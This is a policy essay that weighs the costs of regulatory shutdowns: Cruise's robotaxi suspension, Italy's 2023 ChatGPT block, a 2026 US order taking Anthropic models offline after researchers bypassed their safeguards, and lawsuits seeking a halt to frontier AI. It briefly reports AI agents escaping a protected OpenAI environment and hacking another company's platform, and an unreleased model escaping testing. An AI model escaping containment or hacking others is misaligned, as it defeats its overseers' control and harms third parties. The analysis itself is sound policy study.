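On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The next day Cruise met the Highway Patrol and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. Transport Topics reported that the DMV learned of it from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the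 complete video several times, but the Highway Patrol backed the DMV's account.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order set no deadline and let Cruise return once it had corrected these deficiencies. Tests with a safety driver could continue (Hull and Welch, 2023, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*). A software change could have fixed the pullover, but the missing footage was harder to put right because the DMV depended on companies' own reports to judge their cars. Japan's nuclear regulator faced the same problem with Chubu Electric's false earthquake data.

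Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, which the order did not require. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Cruise paid the pedestrian roughly $10 million and that General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

The suspension applied only to Cruise, and its competitors kept operating. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, drove 2.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024. Its total across all cities rose from 9 million to 40 million, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

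It is not clear that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. Cruise published too little about its mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. But Teoh and colleagues found 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that a reasonable person would probably, or at least possibly, have reported to the police. Human drivers in the San Francisco area, who have 2.72 crashes per million miles, would have that many in about 14 million miles. Given that other robotaxis were available and Cruise could return if it met a condition, the suspension looks proportionate.

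### The cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the first well-known estimate of the harm caused by delaying driverless cars. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios that differ in when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve.

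The model assumes that cars improve with use, since developers learn from every mile and can update the whole fleet. Deploying cars when they are only slightly safer than humans therefore makes them very safe sooner. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. The gain exceeded half a million lives in some scenarios, and waiting did not save lives in the long run in any scenario.

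The largest results depend heavily on learning. If driverless cars drove half of all American miles for 30 years and never got beyond 10% safer, they would save

*42,900 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 ≈ 64,000 lives*

The country would save half a million lives if cars that are 90% safer than human drivers replaced them on every mile for 13 years. Waiting would lead to that many deaths only if it delayed the safest cars by many years. Companies also learn from simulations and from tests with safety drivers, and the more they learn that way, the fewer deaths waiting would cause. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, so the half-million figure is not a forecast.

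The 10% rule is also impractical, because nobody could tell when a car had met it. Chance makes a count of deaths vary by roughly its square root, so a 10% difference stands out only after about 29 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers would cause about 380 deaths. Waymo now drives a little over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would need about 140 years to cover that distance.

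### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is much better. Waymo and the IIHS have each compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. The ranges in Waymo's column of the next table are calculated from its crash counts and cover only chance variation.

| | Waymo's own data | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
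| Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles: humans | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% (79% to 85%) | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death | 95% (85% to 99%) | not estimated |
| Reduction in all crashes that people would report to police | not shown on its main page | 68% (60% to 75%) |

Waymo reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. It publishes the data behind its results, and journals have reviewed its methods, but its own staff did most of the research.

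The IIHS study is independent, although it relies on Waymo's mileage data. Until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers leave about half of crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 crash reports from all driverless companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos. Seven of the 64 had injuries of unknown severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the reduction from 81% to about 72%.

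The two studies agree on the percentage partly by coincidence, because they use different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, while the IIHS averages over a wide area that includes Oakland. Against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower than the human rate, not 90%. That comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that the police would never hear about. The advantage in San Francisco is probably between 47% and 90%.

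Independent researchers have raised other problems:

- **Empty cars.** About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. They cannot explain the 68% fall in crashes of all kinds, or the 93% fall in pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's data.
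- **Slower roads.** Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymos mostly drive on slow city streets. Both studies exclude motorways, but 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones.
- **Other companies.** Only Waymo publishes enough mileage, so the results do not apply to Tesla or to Amazon's Zoox. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common yardstick for safety claims.

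None of these seems large enough to cancel the advantage in injuries. Crash reports also support this advantage. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, who divided Waymo's first 127 million miles by the two fatal crashes it had been in. The result is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a fatal crash involving a Waymo counts entirely against Waymo's miles. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the average spreads that death over the miles of both cars.

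The IIHS figures allow a better comparison. On the streets it studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Westword counts three fatal collisions involving Waymos by August 2026, none considered Waymo's fault. The fleet had driven roughly 300 million miles by then. At the human rate, that distance would have produced about 6.6 fatal crashes. Waymo's three are 55% fewer, but with counts this small the true difference could be from 90% fewer to a third more.

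The data cannot yet show that Waymo prevents deaths, and the company agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that doing so will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo would need eight more years to reach that total at its present pace, or fewer if it keeps growing.

Small numbers of crashes also undermine claims that the cars are dangerous. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of deadly or serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three crashes behind that figure involved a Tesla that hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, at 98 miles per hour. Three crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the ride-hail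 rate.

### What a one-year freeze would cost

Suppose that driverless cars take over a share *s* of all miles and kill people at *r* times the human rate. If total driving stays the same, the number of deaths they avoid each year is

*42,900 × s × (1 − r)*

A one-year freeze adds that many deaths, or prevents some if *r* is above 1. The next table shows the result for Waymo's current 210 million miles a year and for two larger fleets.

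| Death rate relative to humans (*r*) | Deaths added: Waymo today | Deaths added: 1% of miles | Deaths added: 10% of miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, if deaths fall as much as injury crashes | 2.3 | 340 | 3,400 |
| 0.45, the fatal crashes so far | 1.5 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 0.9, RAND's lowest threshold | 0.3 | 40 | 430 |
| 1.3, the top of the present range | −0.8 | −130 | −1,300 |

Freezing Waymo today would therefore change the number of deaths by at most two or three a year. It would also add between 250 and 650 injury crashes, depending on whether the IIHS or the Waymo benchmark is right.

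A freeze leads to many more deaths if it also delays later expansion. If the cars will one day drive 10% of miles at *r* = 0.2, and a freeze now pushes the whole expansion back by a year, the total loss is the number of lives they would save in one year at full scale, or 3,400. Only two or three of those deaths fall in the year of the freeze. A freeze that lets companies keep testing with safety drivers, as California's did for Cruise, should cause a shorter delay.

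Extra driving reduces the benefit. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%, which leads to 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). To cancel the benefit, driving would have to grow to five times its former level at *r* = 0.2, but only to 2.2 times at *r* = 0.45. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so at *r* = 0.45 the empty miles could use up most of the saving in deaths for people who would otherwise drive themselves. The loss is smaller for people who would otherwise use ride-hail, because ride-hail drivers also cover many empty miles. People who would otherwise take a train or bus are probably safer doing so.

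A regulator may also fear that a hidden fault has made the cars twice as deadly as human drivers. If so, freezing them for a year would prevent as many deaths as human drivers would cause over the same miles. If there is no fault and *r* is 0.2, the freeze would instead lead to 80% as many extra deaths. The freeze therefore saves lives on average only if the probability of a fault is above 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%, whatever the size of the fleet. Few suspicions are that strong, so a regulator would usually do better to order a repair or keep the cars out of the places where the fault matters.

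### Recalls

NHTSA has mostly relied on recalls, in which the company corrects its software and the cars stay in service. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Nobody had reported a collision. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes another recall, in June 2026, after cars drove past ramp closures into construction zones.

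The school-bus case looks like a mild undercorrection. The FAA made airlines meet a list of conditions before the 737 MAX could fly again, whereas NHTSA began this check almost a year after Waymo installed its fix. A freeze would have been excessive for a fault that had hurt nobody, but testing the new software around school buses would have been a small burden.

A single software fault can also affect the whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. Koopman worries that one bad update could make every car dangerous, and he wants companies to restart their mileage count after each major change. No version would then have enough miles to judge its death rate. Injuries would give a faster warning. Based on Waymo's own rates, its cars would have about three injury crashes a week over 4 million miles, compared with 15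 for human drivers over the same distance. An update that made the cars as bad as humans would therefore show up within a few weeks, but a rare failure like Cruise's pullover would not.

### Backlash

Some people accept that early deployment saves lives directly but fear that an early accident will turn the public against the technology and delay it for years. Some evidence supports this fear. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the Cruise accident were enough to damage public confidence and end both companies' programmes. Much smaller events have also caused protests. After Waymos killed a cat and hit a dog in late 2025, a San Francisco supervisor urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data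 Shows*.

But a country that waits five years for better cars is certain to lose five years of benefits. If it deploys at once and faces a 20% chance of a backlash, the backlash would have to last more than 25 years for the expected loss to be greater. Waiting would not remove the risk of a backlash either, since cars that are 90% safer than humans and drive 10% of all miles would still kill about 430 people a year. A very long delay is possible. The American nuclear regulator approved no new reactors for more than three decades after Three Mile Island, although weak demand and high costs caused much of that delay.

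Driverless cars have so far stayed in use despite accidents. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing a road in a school zone in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the company said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact (Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident*, 2026). NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates air accidents independently of the regulator, both opened investigations.

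An accident in Dallas in August 2026 was closer to Cruise's. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, and the pedestrian died. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, notes that Waymo was very open about the details. Waymo was still running robotaxis in November, whereas Cruise lost its permits 22 days after an accident that killed nobody. Waymo's openness probably explains part of the difference, but the company also had a far longer safety record and, as far as published accounts show, its car did not drag anyone along the road in a second manoeuvre.

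## Two AI model shutdowns: Italy in 2023 and the United States in June 2026

Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and an American order took two of Anthropic's AI models offline in June 2026. Neither followed an accident with known casualties, so the two cases can be used to study what people lose in a shutdown, but not whether the response was proportionate to a harm. Substitutes are also easier to find than in driving, because people who lose one chatbot can usually open another within minutes or bypass the block.

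### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a breach exposed some users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds, all under the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation:

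- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

All four had presumably been true since the launch, so they do not explain why the order was urgent. The Garante's president signed it alone as an urgent measure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. In legal comments that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, Carlo Blengino complained that the order contained no reasons for its urgency.

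The Garante was much clearer about how the block would end. On 11 April it published nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the block once OpenAI met the first seven. OpenAI had until 30 April to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data and correct or erase false statements about them, change its legal basis for training, and ask users their age. The other two conditions, an advertising campaign about data rights and a plan for real age checks, were due after the service returned. ChatGPT came back on 28 April. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI also made some of the new information available outside Europe.

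None of the conditions changed what ChatGPT could do, and the Garante imposed them under a separate power that does not require a block, so it could have set the same deadline and left the service running. The argument for the block is that it made OpenAI respond quickly. The company wrote to the Garante on 3 April, met its board by video two days later, and had offered to cooperate in writing by 7 April. OpenAI did less well with the advertising campaign, which it had to run only after the service was back. The Garante fined it €15 million in November 2024, partly for failing to run the campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court did so because the case should have passed to the Irish authority.

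### The study behind the "50%" figure

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the block as a natural experiment. They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, of whom 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Using GitHub's timestamps, they compared activity on the Monday and Tuesday before the block with activity on the Monday and Tuesday after it. They then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to remove the effects of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

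They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for others to download. Among users who had listed an employer, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with a usual 2.4%. Their total activity did not fall, and users without a listed employer showed no effect.

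Releases are rare, so the result depends on very few events. About 960 of the Italian users had listed an employer, so a drop of 1.2 points over two days means roughly 23 fewer releases. The margin of error allows for a fall of anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested releases and three other measures on two groups of users, and a standard correction for eight tests would probably make the result statistically insignificant.

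There is more direct evidence that people got around the block. Many turned to a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by about half of their peak level for the period, then faded over the next three days. Use of a harder-to-block version of the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time looking for a way back to ChatGPT and then carried on as before.

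### The revised result

In June 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and covered four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant overall effect on output. The chance that an Italian user did productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from the usual 23.1%. Relative to that usual rate, the margin of error ran from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%.

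Within that average, people with newer accounts did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. People with older accounts resolved fewer reported problems, though that result is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold. Kreitmeir and Raschky think that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

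The 50% figure is therefore out of date, and the researchers no longer stand by it as a measure of output. The newer result is also limited, because it covers only public code and follows users for four days of a four-week block. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool for writing code, and the chatbots Claude and Bard stayed available throughout, so the study measures the loss of one product, not of AI assistance as a whole. It does not cover students, translators or anyone else who used ChatGPT for something other than code.

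*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firm. During the block, the Italian analysts used less AI-generated text and issued relatively fewer earnings forecasts. Because both groups covered the same firm, news about the firm cannot explain the difference.

Their result for share prices is harder to believe. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, reports that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the block. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit earns about 0.6% of its value in a month, so an 8.7% loss equals well over a year's profit. The block lasted only four weeks, and the chatbot was four months old. Investors may have feared a longer or wider ban, or something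 else may have hit the same firms that month, and in either case the fall in share prices would not measure what the block cost.

*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports Jeremy Bertomeu as saying that the Garante acted without consulting those affected and that regulation should rest on cost-benefit analysis. The Garante published no such analysis. But the studies count only costs and put no value on the privacy rights that people gained, so they cannot show that the block was an overcorrection.

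### The American order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release widely, and had shared it only with selected organisations. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards that redirect requests related to hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

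Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

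Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick justified the restrictions by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain what evidence made the restrictions necessary. The government did not publish the letter.

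Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so a rule that withdrew models for a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process set out in law and based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

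### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

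He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The Financial Times, as cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), reported that he lifted the controls because the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

Anthropic described its side of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses.

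### A safeguard, an abuse of power or a misunderstanding

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its best evidence is its tests of other models. Three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, a foreign intelligence service gained nothing from the bypass that it could not get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only the examples in Amazon's report, so somebody might have been able to take the same technique further. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

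People who see the shutdown as a necessary safeguard can point to Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, and to the difficulty of judging a bypass quickly. If an attacker has already used a model to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, withdrawing the model does not erase what the attacker learned. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the problem. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, according to Politico, officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before issuing the order, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

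Some people suspect an abuse of power because of the government's history with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that some people suspected a political motive because the government had not explained why it singled out one company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days before.

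Two facts weigh against a purely political motive. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after a technical fix, and it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The legal basis was weak, however. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had held in three published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. Mayer Brown nonetheless thought the public record gave some factual basis for the worry about foreign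 intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The three readings are compatible, since officials can act on a real worry, under a doubtful power, against a company they already distrust. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first. The answers to these two questions would best distinguish the readings. If both are yes, the order looks much more like a safeguard.

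Shutting down Fable 5 for a few days to check Amazon's report is easy to defend, whatever the motive. Running the same requests through other models takes only days, so the case for keeping Fable 5 off weakened as June went on, unless the government knew something it has not published.

### How to measure what the shutdown cost

Neither Anthropic's statements nor the analyses by Mayer Brown and Just Security put a figure on the cost of the shutdown. The accounting for a withdrawn model is the same as for a closed reactor, with other models in the place of coal. If *N* people would have used the model on each of *d* working days, the cost to users is

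*N × (d × g + k)*

where *g* is what a person gains in a day from this model over the next best one, and *k* is the one-off cost of switching away and back. The important quantity is *g*, and it is usually much smaller than the whole value of using AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people would have used Fable 5 on each of the 12 working days it was off. Fable 5 is worth $5 a day more to each of them than the next best model, and each loses half an hour, worth $25, to switching. The shutdown then costs 1 million × (12 × $5 + $25), or $85 million. The cost falls to $37 million if the daily gain is $1 and rises to $265 million if it is $20. If the attack that the government feared would do $10 billion of damage, the $85 million shutdown breaks even if it has a 0.85% chance of preventing the attack.

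Preventing an attack counts as a benefit of the shutdown only if the attackers needed Fable 5. If Kimi K2.7 would have worked as well for them, the shutdown prevented no attacks, and even a small cost makes it an overcorrection. If the bypass could have opened up the model's full hacking ability, 0.85% is not a high threshold. Testers could settle much of this by giving the same tasks to three groups of skilled people, one using the bypassed model, one the repaired model and one the best freely available alternative, and comparing how far each group gets.

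Estimating the gain to users is harder than it was in Italy. Everybody lost Fable 5 at the same moment, so no country can play the part of Austria and France. It had also been public for only three days, too short a time to show what people would normally have done with it. Three comparisons might still work:

1. **Heavy and light users.** Anthropic's records would show who used Fable 5 most between 9 and 12 June. If the model mattered, these customers' work should have slowed more than that of customers who had barely tried it. Researchers would have to follow them to rival products as well, because work that moved elsewhere is not lost.
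2. **Early and late returns.** Some organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June while others were still waiting at the end of the month. Comparing how many software flaws each group found and repaired per week would measure the loss to defenders, which is a countervailing risk of the same kind as the one the order was meant to reduce. The government chose the early group because it runs important infrastructure, so each organisation should be compared with its own earlier record.
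3. **A staggered return.** Anthropic could have restored Fable 5 to a randomly chosen half of its customers a few days before the rest. That would have given the cleanest estimate of all, and a company or regulator could plan for it next time.

Any such study needs many users. The Italian estimate, based on over 36,000 people, had a margin of error of about 6% either way. Cutting the margin to 1% would take around 1.5 million people. A complete account would also include the harmless requests that the new classifier blocks and any releases by other companies that the order delayed. It would count the improvement in safeguards as a benefit of the order, but only to the extent that Anthropic would not have made the same repair with its models still running.

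Such a withdrawal probably does more harm now than in 2023, when few firms depended on a chatbot. The four members of Congress wrote that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on advanced AI, including for finding and repairing security flaws.

### Notice, reasons and conditions for lifting

| | Italy, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | About 90 minutes, possibly after an informal request |
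| Reasons | Four stated grounds, but none for the urgency | Named risk of foreign military use; no evidence given and letter unpublished |
| Who lost access | Users in Italy | Users everywhere |
| Conditions for lifting | Nine, published after 12 days | None published |
| Length | Four weeks | 18 days, with partial easing after 14 |

The American shutdown was shorter, although the government never published its conditions for ending it. Officials told Anthropic privately that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns, and senior people on both sides met often. Private talks can work quickly when one company and one department both want a settlement, but customers could not tell whether to wait or move their work elsewhere, and other developers could not tell whether their own models would be next. In Italy, anyone could read on 11 April exactly what OpenAI had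 to do. During the 2021 vaccine pause, people instead knew the date of the meeting that would review it.

Secrecy was easier to justify in the American case than it would have been in Italy. Advance notice of a withdrawal gives an attacker a few more days with the model, and others might learn the bypass from a detailed explanation. Neither reason applies to disclosing the conditions for the model's return. The Commerce Department could have announced that Fable 5 would return once independent testers had confirmed that the technique no longer worked, without describing the technique.

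Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The June order lacked the first of these, a comparison with existing tools, at least in public. A regulator could use such a scale to set one threshold for stopping a model and another for letting it return. The companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so the government has reason to set the thresholds itself.

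## Proposals to halt frontier AI: what a cost-benefit calculation would need

The American order of June 2026 took two finished AI models away from their users for 18 days. Since then, campaigners, legislators and a state government have asked for a halt to the development of the next models.

### The proposals and their opponents

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The suit relies on a California law against unfair competition. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, building AI that matches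 or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. No judge had ruled on these claims by 13 November.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. OpenAI noticed only days later. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

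Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*). Companies would then need approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, but Democrats have since won control. Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without a third party's approval (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*).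 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide ban by treaty with no end date.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He does want them to slow down. President Trump favours rapid development to stay ahead of China. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit by paying subscribers who say that the four companies broke antitrust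 law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make their subscriptions worth less.

### Stopping training, release or use

"Halt" can mean three different things, and each has its own costs.

OpenAI voluntarily stopped building more capable models in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). During a halt like this, people keep every model they already use and lose only the improvements they would have had later. A company can restart training whenever it likes, but the lost time may delay every later model, just as a freeze on driverless cars could delay their whole expansion.

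A halt on release keeps a finished model inside the company. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September. The company's researchers can keep studying such a model, so they lose little. But the agents in the July incident started inside OpenAI's own systems, so a halt on release alone would not have stopped them.

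Withdrawing a deployed model takes away something people already depend on, so the losses start on the first day, as they did in June 2026. It is also the easiest halt to undo, since a company can switch a model back on within a day. Withdrawal fails if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because other people can run their own copies.

The plaintiffs in San Francisco are asking for the first two kinds of halt. Their strongest evidence, the July incident, supports a halt on training much better than a halt on release.

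### The nuclear method, term by term

The net cost of closing a reactor was the harm from substitutes plus the added private cost, minus the accident harm avoided and any other benefits. Each of these terms is harder to estimate for a halt to frontier AI.

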